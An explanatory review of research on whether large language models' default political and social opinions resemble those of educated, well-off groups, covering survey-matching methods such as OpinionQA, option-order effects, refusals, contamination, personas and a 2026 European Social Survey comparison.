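# Do language models reproduce the opinions of educated elites rather than mass publics?

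## Elites, mass publics and the stances of language models

Most economists think tariffs, which are taxes on imported goods, leave the country that imposes them poorer on the whole, and would lower them. Many voters would keep or raise them to protect jobs at home. When asked whether tariffs should be lowered, a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude will often survey the arguments. If asked for a plain yes or no, it usually gives one, and that answer is closer to one group's view than to the other's. Several research teams have compared such answers from large language models, the text-predicting programs on which chatbots run, with opinion surveys. They found that the answers resemble the views of educated, well-off people more than those of the population at large. It is still unclear whether this finding holds up and what produces it.

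The mass public is easier to define than the elite. It is the whole adult population of a country, as a representative survey estimates it. The elite–mass gap is the difference between an elite's answers and the mass public's answers to the same question.

### Three kinds of elite

In studies of language models, "elites" mostly refers to people with degrees and professional jobs, who make up a third or more of adults in many rich countries. Economists who write about public opinion usually mean subject experts, the few people who study a question for a living. Political scientists often mean political and business decision-makers, such as legislators, senior officials, military officers and executives.

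Elite groups overlap, but they don't always agree. A trade economist and the head of a steel company both belong to an elite, but they are likely to disagree about steel tariffs. Economists are divided on raising the minimum wage, while many graduates support it and many employers oppose it. A model whose answers favour the increase would match the views of those graduates but not those employers, and there would be no expert consensus for it to match. The claim that models think like elites can therefore be tested only if it specifies which elite.

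### How a model comes to have a stance

A language model starts out as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers run enormous quantities of text (web pages, books, computer code) through it, one fragment at a time. The model assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the actual next fragment slightly more probable. Trillions of these predictions produce a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not yet been trained how to respond. Given a question about tariffs, it may continue with an answer, four more questions in the same style, or an argument from an internet forum. If it answers, the probabilities it assigns to yes and no depend on the text it was trained on. People who write and publish produced that text, and they are not a representative sample of any country.

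Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer pays people, called raters, to write examples of good replies, which the model learns to imitate. Raters also read pairs of replies to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a separate reward model, which gives every reply a score. They usually assume that a rater prefers reply A to reply B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either reply, and if A scores two points higher, the rater picks A about 88% of the time. The assistant then produces many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the assistant more likely to give replies that score well. Many developers also write rules of conduct and have a model judge replies against them, which replaces some of the raters' work.

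A language model's opinions can come from any of three groups: the people who wrote its training text, the crowd workers who gave feedback, and the developers who decided what to collect and how to train. Stanford HAI's *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) lists these sources. It is by the researchers behind OpinionQA, an early comparison of models with American demographic groups.

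Post-training seems to shift the political stances of language models a great deal. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, put policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, to the base and post-trained versions of three model families. The base versions' answers mostly placed them near the political centre, while all three post-trained versions were near the average strong Democrat. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) reports that the reward models it studied best matched people from the American South with less formal education, although the choice of reward model made more difference than any demographic attribute. This is some evidence against the explanation that the views of educated, liberal raters reach language models through the reward model.

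Aldahoul and colleagues define ideology by behaviour. A model has an ideology if it expresses a fairly stable pattern of positions when people question it repeatedly, which doesn't require it to believe anything. Political scientists do much the same when they infer legislators' ideology from roll-call votes. But a model's answers depend much more heavily on the prompt, so it has a family of response patterns, one for each role or instruction, and no single underlying ideology.

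The stance that matters most for the question of elites is the default stance, the position a model's answers express when it has no persona and no information about the user. Persona prompting, which tells the model to answer as, for example, a retired farmer from Ohio, tests what the model has learned about retired farmers. The two can be hard to separate in practice. The main survey prompt that Aldahoul and colleagues used told each model to pretend to be a U.S. voter. When they removed that instruction, agreement with the original answers averaged about 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When they asked for an answer "as an LLM", several models refused to take positions, but agreement averaged above 0.6 among those that still mostly answered. The answers are consistent enough across prompts to be called a stance, but they vary too much for a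 single prompt to measure it reliably.

### The claim and its rivals

If a chatbot's answers are closer to those of graduates than to those of other people, it may be matching educated people. But graduates in many rich countries also lean left on social questions and agree more often with experts, and the graduates in the survey may mostly be Americans. So the chatbot could instead be matching people on the social left, experts or Americans. Well-chosen questions can distinguish between these explanations.

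| Models match | On tariffs they should answer | What else should hold |
|---|---|---|
| People with degrees and professional jobs | As graduates do, whatever the left thinks | Graduates match better than non-graduates within each party and each country |
| The political left | As the left does | Left-wing non-graduates match better than right-wing graduates |
| Subject experts, because the experts are right | For lower tariffs, as economists do | No steady lean where experts are divided |
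| Rich Western countries | As the typical citizen of those countries does | Within one country, education makes little difference |
| Nobody consistently | Differently with wording, language and format | A lean on one test fails to carry over to another |

A good deal of evidence suggests that language models' stances resemble those of the left. On the 2022 election survey, every model that Aldahoul and colleagues placed among American voters fell on the Democratic side. Across models and issues, roughly half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's. The tilt was strongest on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare, while on gun control, immigration and taxes most models fell between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that OLMo 3 and other models similarly support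 a larger welfare state and environmental protection and oppose free-market economic policy. This opposition to free-market policy fits the left better than it fits economists, at least on questions where economists favour markets.

The idea that models follow experts has had more attention in the press. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, discusses the writer Dan Williams's argument that social media moved influence away from experts and that language models are moving it back. The same month, John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times reported, in a passage reproduced by The Living Library, that chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions and towards moderate, "expert-aligned" ones. But moderate positions are not necessarily the ones experts hold, and in the same analysis Grok pulls people towards the centre-right while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pull them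 towards the centre-left. If models agreed with experts simply because the experts were right, models from different companies should pull people in the same direction.

In an older and more direct test, *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked four models of the GPT-4o generation for yes or no answers on two sets of policies, without giving them a voter profile. The first set covered five topics with a settled expert consensus: cutting carbon emissions, the safety of genetically modified organisms, free trade, water fluoridation and vaccination. Every model's default stance agreed with the experts on all five. The second set contained fifteen contested proposals with no stable consensus, and on these the default stances leaned liberal. Expertise can explain the models' stances on the first set, but not their liberal lean on the second.

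How closely language models match people's opinions varies with country as well as social position. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that models match opinion in countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile better than opinion in Myanmar or Egypt. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) examined both factors by comparing ten commercial models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. Richer and more educated respondents matched the models better, and so did respondents from more Western countries. Country alone explained about as much of the variation between individuals as fifteen social characteristics put together, and the combination explained substantially more than either. Wightman and colleagues prompted only in English, which may exaggerate the Western tilt. In the 2025 study,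 changing the prompt language steered models towards the opinions of that language's speakers in over 82% of 240 cases.

The best evidence that language models don't consistently share any one group's opinions comes from Switzerland. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler 2026) tested models on the questionnaire that Swiss candidates fill in before elections, which asks about policy proposals in general terms, and on 48 real federal referenda with the government's official summaries. On the questionnaire, models agreed most with the left and least with the right. On the referenda, most models agreed best with the centre and centre-right parties, and a model's position on one test did not predict its position on the other. Two models voted no on the great majority of proposals, both progressive and conservative.

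The referenda had already happened, and the prompts gave each vote's title and date. GPT-5.4 sided with the actual result in 47 of 48 cases, which could reflect centrism but looks at least as much like memory. In the American survey, Aldahoul and colleagues measured how much each respondent mixed liberal and conservative answers, with higher scores meaning more mixed. The median voter scored about 0.79, strong partisans 0.61 and the models 0.60, so by this measure the models are more consistent than most voters.

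Issues on which educated opinion differs from left-wing opinion could help show whether a model's stances follow education or politics. Genetically modified food is a candidate, since scientific bodies judge it safe while much of the organised opposition has come from environmental groups. Tariffs are another, because trade unions and left-wing parties have long defended them in many countries. They are a weaker test in the United States today, where Republican voters have warmed to tariffs under Donald Trump, so a model's support for free trade is no longer clear evidence against a left-wing lean. The other approach is to split survey respondents by both education and party. If left-wing non-graduates match a model better than right-wing graduates do, politics explains the model's stances better than education does.

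### Who elites are and what positions they hold

Political scientists faced a similar problem earlier, when comparing human elites with mass publics. Decision-makers hold power and have experience of using it, but they are also older, more often male and far more often university graduates than the public. Joshua Kertzer argues in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (American Journal of Political Science, 2022) that scholars have overstated the gap, and that much of the remaining gap in attitudes comes from elites' demographic characteristics rather than the expertise that goes with their positions.

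Part of Kertzer's evidence comes from experiments that researchers had run on both decision-makers and ordinary citizens. Kertzer compared how much each treatment (an experimental change, such as a different description of the same policy) affected the two groups. The effects differed significantly in 39 of 162 comparisons, and in only 19, or about 12%, after a correction for the number of tests.

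Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, found the result broadly robust but less informative than it seems. They dropped 23 treatments that were placebos, non-political or otherwise unsuitable. Of the remaining 139, only 28 had a significant effect on the public. When a treatment affects neither elites nor citizens, the lack of a gap between them is little evidence that they think alike. Among those 28, the two groups differed significantly in 43% of cases. That figure probably overstates the difference somewhat, because selecting treatments with a large measured effect in one group makes a gap between the groups more likely. Even so, the evidence that elites and citizens respond alike is weaker than the 12% suggested.

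The evidence on attitudes matters more for language models. Kertzer used paired surveys of 5,741 American foreign-policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public, in twelve waves from 1975 to 2018. The correlation between the two groups' attitudes across questions ranged from 0.38 (in 2016) to 0.80 (in 1986) before adjustment for demographic characteristics, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after it. Guntermann and Lenz found an unadjusted correlation of 0.87 in the experiments' control groups, which cover subjects beyond foreign policy. The correlation can be high even when the gap between leaders and the public is large. It would be perfect if leaders were 20 points more favourable than the public on every question.

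A match between a model and decision-makers could therefore reflect the decision-makers' age, sex and education rather than their position. In an invented example, 70% of foreign-policy leaders support a treaty, compared with 50% of the public and 65% of members of the public with the same mix of age, sex and education as the leaders. Those demographic differences account for 15 of the 20 points between leaders and the public. A model that supports the treaty agrees with most leaders, but also with most people of the same background who have never held office. A study would have to compare the model with both groups to show that it reproduces the views of decision-makers in particular. Researchers can adjust only the human data for demographics, because a model has no age, sex or education.

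The adjustment explains the gap but does not remove it, because people without degrees belong to the mass public. Even if education accounts for the whole difference, a model that gives the leaders' answers rather than those of the unadjusted majority still departs from majority opinion. Kertzer's result also does not show why education goes with different answers. Graduates may know more, or they may have different interests and friends. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an estimate of what the same public would think if it were well informed.

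Elites are also an unreliable source on what the public thinks. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,852 foreign-policy elites with 13,687 members of the American public and found that the elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. Models learn from published text, and much of the published commentary on public opinion comes from people in or near such circles, so a chatbot's description of what ordinary voters want is no substitute for a survey.

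## How a model's answers are compared with a group's opinions

Researchers usually compare a model's opinions with a group's by giving the model questions from an existing survey. They then compare its answers with those of graduates, Democrats, retired people or the whole adult population. The survey already records who gave which answer. Getting comparable answers from the model is harder because a model is not a sample of people, and several choices in the procedure can make it look more or less like a group than it is.

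### From survey question to match score

Most later studies follow the pattern of OpinionQA, by researchers at Stanford HAI. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from fifteen Pew Research polls, on subjects from guns to personal relationships. For each question, they calculated the share of respondents who chose each option, both overall and within 60 demographic groups. They applied Pew's survey weights, which give more influence to respondents from groups underrepresented in the poll.

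The researchers give the model a question with lettered options, followed by the word "Answer:", and record the logarithm of the probability that it assigns to each letter as the next piece of text. In their example, which asks how much easy access to guns contributes to gun violence, the log-probabilities were −0.6 for "a great deal", −0.8 for "a fair amount" and below −13 for the other two options. Exponentiating these and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 55% and 45% for the first two options and almost zero for the others. A single prompt therefore produces a distribution of answers in the same form as a group's.

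Researchers can't see these probabilities for many commercial models, so they can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. Wightman and colleagues asked each model each European Social Survey question 20 times and kept the most common answer.

OpinionQA's match score is

match score = average over all questions of (1 − WD / (N − 1))

where N is the number of options and WD is the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution and the group's. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, if moving all the answers by one option counts as 1. Moving a tenth of the answers by two options costs 0.2. The largest possible distance is N − 1, when everyone in one distribution is at the top of the scale and everyone in the other is at the bottom, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

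The researchers chose this distance because survey options usually have an order. If every respondent says "a great deal", a model that says "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that says "not at all", but the two models would be equally wrong under many other measures. "Refused" doesn't fit into that order, so the researchers left it out and compared refusal rates separately.

Wightman and colleagues compare the model with one person at a time. For each question, they divide the distance between the person's answer and the model's by the number of options, N, and subtract the result from 1. They average these scores over questions to score each person, then over people to score each group. When the model has only one answer per question, this method is nearly the same as the one based on Wasserstein distance, since the average distance from a fixed answer to each group member's answer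 equals the Wasserstein distance to the group's distribution. But Wightman and colleagues divide by N, while the other method divides by N − 1, so a score of 0.7 does not mean the same thing in both studies. With individual scores, researchers can also use regression to test whether education still matters among people of the same country and income.

### What the score rewards

In an invented example, a question has four options, from 1 ("strongly agree") to 4 ("strongly disagree"). The public's answers split 10/25/40/25% and graduates' answers split 30/35/25/10%. The Wasserstein distance is the sum of the gaps between the two groups' cumulative shares. After one, two and three options, those shares are 10, 35 and 75% for the public and 30, 65 and 90% for graduates. The gaps are 20, 30 and 15 points, so the distance is 0.65. The formula gives graduates a score of 1 − 0.65/3 = 0.783 against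 the public.

| Who answers | Score against the public | Score against graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 0.783 | 1 |
| Model that always picks option 3 | 0.767 | 0.650 |
| Model that always picks option 2 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Model that always picks option 1 | 0.400 | 0.617 |
| Model that spreads its answers evenly | 0.900 | 0.883 |

Option 3 is the public's most common answer. A model that always picks it still scores slightly worse against the public than graduates do, even though most graduates are on the other side of the question, because the formula penalises the model for always giving the same answer. A low score against the public is therefore poor evidence that a model disagrees with the public. The difference between a model's scores against two groups is more useful. The model that always picks option 3 scores 0.117 higher against the public than against graduates, and the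 one that always picks option 2 scores 0.083 higher against graduates than against the public.

The difference shows which way a model leans but not how far, so the two columns have to be read together. A model that always picks option 1 is 0.217 closer to graduates than to the public, the largest difference possible on this question. Yet it matches graduates less well than the model that picks option 2, because it overshoots their position. This matters for the rival explanations of the elite match, because a model well to the left of most graduates would also look "closer to graduates" on any question where graduates lean left.

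Averaging across questions also shrinks the differences. If graduates and the public give identical answers to nine questions out of ten and differ as above on the tenth, the gap of 0.083 becomes about 0.008. Gaps of one or two hundredths are normal in this literature, and they can result from large disagreements on a few questions.

### Collapse to one answer

A model collapses to one answer when it gives nearly all probability to one option on a question where people divide among several. The Stanford HAI researchers found that text-davinci-003, a post-trained OpenAI model from 2022, typically put more than 99% on a single option. It gave approval of Joe Biden a probability above 99%, which no real group of Democrats would match. To test whether the model was unrepresentative or had only collapsed, the researchers sharpened each group's distribution until its most common answer dominated,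 then compared again. The model's answers were close to the most common answers of liberals and moderates, so it shared their political lean but exaggerated how much they agree among themselves.

*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) offers a simple explanation for why a model's answers can collapse onto the most common opinion. Suppose a share p₁ of people hold the most common opinion, p₂ the next, and so on, and a model gives those answers with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on. The chance that it agrees with a randomly chosen person is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …. This is at most p₁ and, barring ties, reaches p₁ only if the model always gives the most common answer. With the public in the example, a model that always picks option 3 agrees with 40% of people, while one that copies the public's distribution exactly agrees with only 29.5%. Training that rewards agreement with an unknown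 user therefore rewards this collapse.

Li and colleagues extend this argument to next-word prediction in general, which is less convincing. The penalty in pretraining is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies, so assigning 100% probability to an answer that occurs 40% of the time would increase a base model's penalty. The argument fits post-training better, because post-training rewards each reply separately.

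Newer models differ a good deal in how consistently they answer. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in all 20 attempts on 77% of the questions it answered, and DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%. Keeping only the most common of the 20 answers discards this variation and treats every model as if it always gave the same answer. Wightman and colleagues checked the effect of this by resampling both the models' answers and the respondents. The overall scores changed considerably, but the differences between social groups stayed stable. They conclude that an individual score means little.

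Wightman and colleagues single out two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, for answering near the middle of the scale. These models also have the two highest scores against the whole population, 0.745 and 0.708. A middle answer is never very far from anyone's, which may help explain their scores. To test whether this could also produce differences between groups, Wightman and colleagues scored an imaginary model that always picks the exact midpoint. It matched some groups better than others, because some groups give more extreme answers, but the pattern differed too much from their main results to explain them.

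### The order of the options

The last row of the table poses the biggest problem for studies of this kind. A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options has no opinion, yet it scores as closer to the public than graduates do. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) argue in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* that something like this explains many of the published matches between models and groups.

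In one study, researchers first put 25 questions to 43 models. The questions came from the American Community Survey, a census survey about matters such as sex, health insurance and employment. The models' answers depended heavily on the letter and position of each option. To measure this, the researchers asked each question with the options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders, and recorded how often each model chose the letter A. A model that responds only to content would choose A half the time on a two-option question, whatever the options are. All the models deviated substantially from that, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer often chose A almost regardless of what it stood for.

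Averaging a model's answers over different orders of the options removes its bias toward a position, but often shows little preference among the options themselves. If a model always picks A, and each option is listed as A equally often, the average is an equal split. After this correction, the base models' answers were close to an equal split on every question. Post-trained models varied more, but even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census than to an equal split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

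Census questions are an odd test because a model has no sex or health insurance, so an even spread of answers is arguably sensible. The result is more damaging for opinion surveys, including the Pew polls behind OpinionQA, where models also best matched the groups with the most evenly spread answers. These groups include people on low incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics, the same groups that OpinionQA's base models matched best. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the later shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups could also be an artefact.

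That conclusion goes further than their evidence. Three of the most heavily trained models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct, did not fit the pattern before the correction for option order. The Stanford HAI researchers had also repeated their analysis with the options reordered and report that their results held. The objection is strongest for base models and weakest for a model that keeps choosing the same option wherever it appears in the list. Researchers can test for this problem by scoring a baseline whose answers are spread evenly across the options. If that baseline also scores as closer to graduates than to non-graduates, the real models' match with graduates needs to be clearly larger than the baseline's.

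Order effects persist, but they are small in many recent models. *QSTN* (2025) cites a test of nine models, all of which favoured options at the end of the list. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports on newer models that answered each question 33 times, 12 of them with the options reversed. In 83% of model-question pairs, the model gave the same answer every time. Coming first gave an answer an advantage of only about 2 percentage points. GPT-5 mini was an exception, with shifts of up to 23 points on yes-or-no questions. Researchers cannot tell in advance which models are exceptions, so they still need to ask each question with the options in several orders. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, treats this as the only workable remedy for hosted models that return text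 without probabilities. On an agree–disagree scale, reversing the options is enough to reveal an order effect and keeps the scale readable.

### Refusals, forced choices and free text

A model that declines to answer a question drops out of the comparison on that question, and models decline some kinds of questions more than others. In the European study, refusal rates ranged from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. To compare all ten models on the same questions, Wightman and colleagues removed eight that at least one model had refused in all 20 attempts. Most were about controversial topics or particular institutions. The eight included questions about where one stands between left and right, and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. Many respondents had also skipped these two.

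Using only the common questions changed a model's overall score by up to 0.03, which is as large as many of the gaps between social groups in that study. Leaving out the other questions could also hide gaps if those are the questions on which graduates and other people disagree. Readers can judge these effects only if a study reports refusals for each question and gives results with and without the affected questions.

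Researchers can instead press the model to pick an answer. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, studied the effect of this using the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz with 62 propositions and no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier studies they found had used prompts meant to make the model pick an option. Without such a prompt, none of the ten models they tested gave a usable answer to more than 76% of the propositions, and three of the four GPT models gave none. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, 63 gave arguments for both sides and only 6 were refusals.

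The wording of the instructions also affected whether models answered. The researchers tried increasingly forceful instructions, ending with a claim that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Even then, GPT-4 hardly ever complied. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the instructions included threats.

Röttger and colleagues then slightly reworded the prompts for the two most compliant models, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten such paraphrases, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. The largest shifts in overall position were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test.

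Finally, they had the models write in free text, for example a blog post that takes a clear stance on the proposition. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, most multiple-choice answers agreed and most free texts disagreed. No proposition changed in the opposite direction. This pattern looks more like a tendency to agree in multiple choice, to disagree in free text, or both, than a purely political difference between the formats. One of the earlier studies they review supports this interpretation, since GPT-3.5 appeared much more centrist when the propositions were negated. If most of a questionnaire's propositions lean one way politically, a model that tends to agree will appear to lean that way too. Asking each question in both a positive and a negative form removes most of that effect.

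These were models from 2023. Defenders of fixed-choice tests can also reasonably reply that models lean in the same direction on many different political tests, and *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence of this. Röttger and colleagues' results partly agree, since both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every paraphrase. The broad direction of a model's lean seems fairly robust, but its answer to any one question is much less so. This limits what can be learned from the few questions, such as those on trade, that can distinguish graduates' opinions from those of the left.

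Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the situations where people use them, varying the prompt extensively and limiting claims to the setting tested. Wightman and colleagues gave the model a scale but did not otherwise prescribe the form of its reply, then extracted the answer from the reply. For 127 replies that were more than a single number, the extracted answers agreed with human readers' interpretations 97.6% of the time.

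### Questions the model has seen before

Survey questions and their results are on the internet, so many of them are in the training text. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, call exposure to test items during training "data contamination" and warn that a model may then reproduce memorised patterns. The evidence is clearest for psychological questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) covers 21 models and four widely used questionnaires. The models could recall items accurately, identify how answers were scored and adjust their own answers to reach a specified score.

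Although opinion polls have no correct answers to memorise, a model could memorise their published headline results. It might then give the public's most common answer, which would tend to hide a lean towards graduates' opinions. Developers could also train a model to do well on a particular questionnaire, and which way this shifted its answers would depend on what they considered a good result.

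The usual check for memorisation is to reword a well-known question and see whether the answer changes. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) does this with the trolley problem, in which a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. The small model Zephyr 7B favoured intervening in 16% of responses to the classic version and 84% to a version set in the sky. But Röttger and colleagues reversed answers by changing a single word in the question, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the original was memorised. A better test would compare how much rewording changes answers to famous questions with how much it changes answers to new ones.

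New questions, or surveys too recent to be in the training text, reduce the problem more reliably. Wightman and colleagues chose the European Social Survey partly because the usual source, the World Values Survey, is so likely to be in models' training text, along with its results. They used the wave of interviews from 2023 and 2024, but the survey has run since 2002 and repeats many of its questions, so some of the wording was probably in the training text.

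### Personas mistaken for defaults

These comparisons concern a model's default stance, but many studies that appear to measure the same thing add a persona. OpinionQA tested the two separately. For the default, the prompt contained only the question. For the persona tests, the researchers described a group through an answer to an earlier survey question ("In politics today, do you consider yourself a…"), a short biography, or an instruction to pretend to be a member. They used whichever worked best for each question. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group described, but the groups they had matched worst by default still had a poorer match than the others.

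Assigning personas to a model can change its dominant answer. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 about abortion law, first with no persona and then as 395 different kinds of American, defined by sex, race, education and religion. Without a persona, its dominant answer was that abortion should always be a matter of personal choice, which was also the most common answer among the survey's respondents. When they weighted the personas' answers to match the US population, the dominant answer was that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. A study that reported only the persona result would misrepresent both GPT-4's default stance and the American public's.

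Personas also make collapse worse. On unauthorised immigration, GPT-4 gave more than 95% of its probability to one answer for nearly all the personas. Only about 30% of the matching groups of real people agreed that strongly, and even this figure is probably too high, because the survey groups averaged about 16 respondents and a group of one is always unanimous. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, found the same narrowing when they put 193 World Values Survey questions to Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, 500 times each. Personas brought the model's average answers closer to those of nine of the ten groups tested, all except liberals, but reduced the spread of its answers, which was already too small. The model's default answers may already have been close to those of liberals, or the liberal persona may have moved them too far.

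A persona can also be hard to spot. The line "You are responding to a survey in the United States" implies something about who is answering, as Aldahoul and colleagues' voter instruction did. Researchers can address this by publishing the full prompt and running the same questions without that line. If the model's answers match those of graduates only when the line is present, the match is due to the persona.

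## Whether models match people with more education, income and status

The idea that language models answer like educated, well-off people comes largely from OpinionQA. That study's results are dated, since the nine models it tested are from 2022 or earlier, and only some of them matched educated people.

### OpinionQA: one company's models

The models, from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, had between 350 million and 178 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The Stanford HAI researchers compared each model's default answers to the 1,498 Pew questions with the answers of 60 American groups. They divided education into six levels, from less than high school to postgraduate, and income into five bands, from under $30,000 a year to $100,000 or more.

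The base models from OpenAI and AI21 had similar profiles, best matching people on low incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models best matched liberals, people on high incomes, the well educated and the non-religious, but AI21's post-trained model still resembled the base models. So post-training did not guarantee a match with educated people, and of these two companies, only OpenAI's post-training produced one at the time. The base models' match with low-income groups is the less secure finding, because a model that spreads its answers evenly across the options also matches those groups.

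The group that a model matched best could still be a poor match. All 60 groups, even the least typical, were closer to the American public as a whole than any of the nine models was. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. All nine also matched certain groups badly, including people aged 65 and over, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. In Stanford HAI's summary for general readers, *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), the researchers caution developers against treating OpinionQA as a target to optimise, since an exact match with public opinion could be a bad goal too.

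A model's average over 1,498 questions could conceal differences between topics, such as agreeing with graduates on science and with everyone else on the rest. To check for this, the researchers sorted the questions into 23 broad topics and recorded which group each model matched best on each one. The ideological group that OpenAI's post-trained models matched best varied by topic. Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which leaned liberal overall, matched conservatives on religion. The education group they matched best varied much less. This is modest evidence against the idea that the models matched graduates only because they leaned liberal, since the match with graduates should then have varied with the liberal lean.

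However, this check depends only on which group a model matches best. A model that matched postgraduates better than everyone else by 0.001 on all 23 topics would count as perfectly consistent. The charts of group scores have a similar drawback, because their colours run from each model's worst-matched group to its best-matched one, however close the two scores are.

Later work suggests roughly how large an education gap on these questions could be. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found 156 OpinionQA questions on which the most common answer differs between graduates and people with no more than a high-school education, compared with 200 on which it differs between Democrats and Republicans. On the remaining questions, roughly nine in ten, the two education groups share a most common answer and differ only in how many people give it.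 *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, a newer model, had match scores of 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans on nearly the same set of questions, a gap of 0.047. Since people disagree less by education than by party, an education gap much larger than 0.047 would be surprising.

### Ten models and 50,116 Europeans

The best recent evidence comes from the European study that Wightman and colleagues published in August 2026. They report that only OpinionQA had previously examined how well models match social groups within a country, and it covered only the United States.

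The study tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, three Claude models from Anthropic (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7), DeepSeek V3 and V4, and Mistral Large and Mistral Medium 3.5. Mistral Medium 3.5 counts as two of the ten models because it was run at two levels of reasoning effort. Those two runs gave similar answers, as did the two GPT models and the two DeepSeek models, so the study provides fewer than ten independent tests.

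The respondents were aged 15 and over and lived in 29 European countries and Israel. The study covers all 47 of the survey's questions on values and opinions that were not specific to one country. Twenty-one come from a standard values questionnaire, in which respondents rate how much they are like a described person, such as someone who finds it important to be rich. The others cover subjects such as trust, climate change, European integration, income differences, gay rights and relations between women and men.

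For each group, Wightman and colleagues subtracted the whole sample's average match score from the group's average, then averaged that difference over the ten models. They did not weight countries by population, so that respondents in the largest countries would not dominate the results.

Match scores rose with almost every marker of social position. People who felt most comfortable on their household income scored 0.0385 higher than those who found it hardest to get by. Scores also rose with income itself and were higher for people who grew up without money troubles. More educated people scored higher too, with a noticeable jump between a master's degree and a doctorate. People in white-collar occupations scored higher than those in other jobs. Unemployed people tended to score low, but how low varied considerably between models.

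Scores differed more by religion than by class. The widest gap for any social trait, including education, was 0.051, between Protestants and Muslims. Muslims scored 0.035 below the average. Eastern Orthodox respondents also scored low, and religious people in general scored lower than non-religious people. Migration background made much less difference. People with a Western immigrant background scored above average and those with a non-Western one below it, but they were only 0.0068 apart. Respondents who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority scored 0.01 below the average.

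The ranking of groups was similar across models, with a few exceptions. Women scored 0.0095 higher than men on average, but men scored slightly higher for Claude Opus 4.7. The models shared no common pattern by age. The youngest and oldest respondents both scored below average when the ten models were combined, but this came from averaging age patterns that went in different directions.

Scores depended more on the model than on the respondent's social position. Overall scores ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7, a difference more than four times the household-income gap. Europeans who struggle to get by are usually closer to Opus 4.7's answers than financially comfortable Europeans are to GPT-5.5's. Some of the difference between the models arises because Opus 4.7 tends to answer near the middle of the scale.

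### How large the gaps are

Whether 0.0385 is a large gap depends on how much scores vary between individuals, which can be estimated from two of the study's figures. For Claude Opus 4.6, the average scores of the 30 countries have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) of 0.0315, and country explains 27.8% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) between individuals. The standard deviation between individuals is therefore about 0.0315/√0.278, or 0.06. The same calculation for Mistral Large gives 0.062. These estimates are rough because they treat all countries as having equally large samples.

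The table compares some of the gaps with that spread. Its last column gives the chance that a random member of the better-matched group scores higher than a random member of the other, assuming that scores in both groups follow a bell curve. If there were no gap, this chance would be 50%.

| Groups compared | Gap in match score | Gap in standard deviations | Chance that the better-matched group's member scores higher |
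|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 | 1.5 | 85% |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 | 0.85 | 73% |
| Most and least comfortable on household income | 0.039 | 0.64 | 67% |
| Women and men | 0.010 | 0.16 | 54% |
| Western and non-Western immigrant background | 0.007 | 0.11 | 53% |

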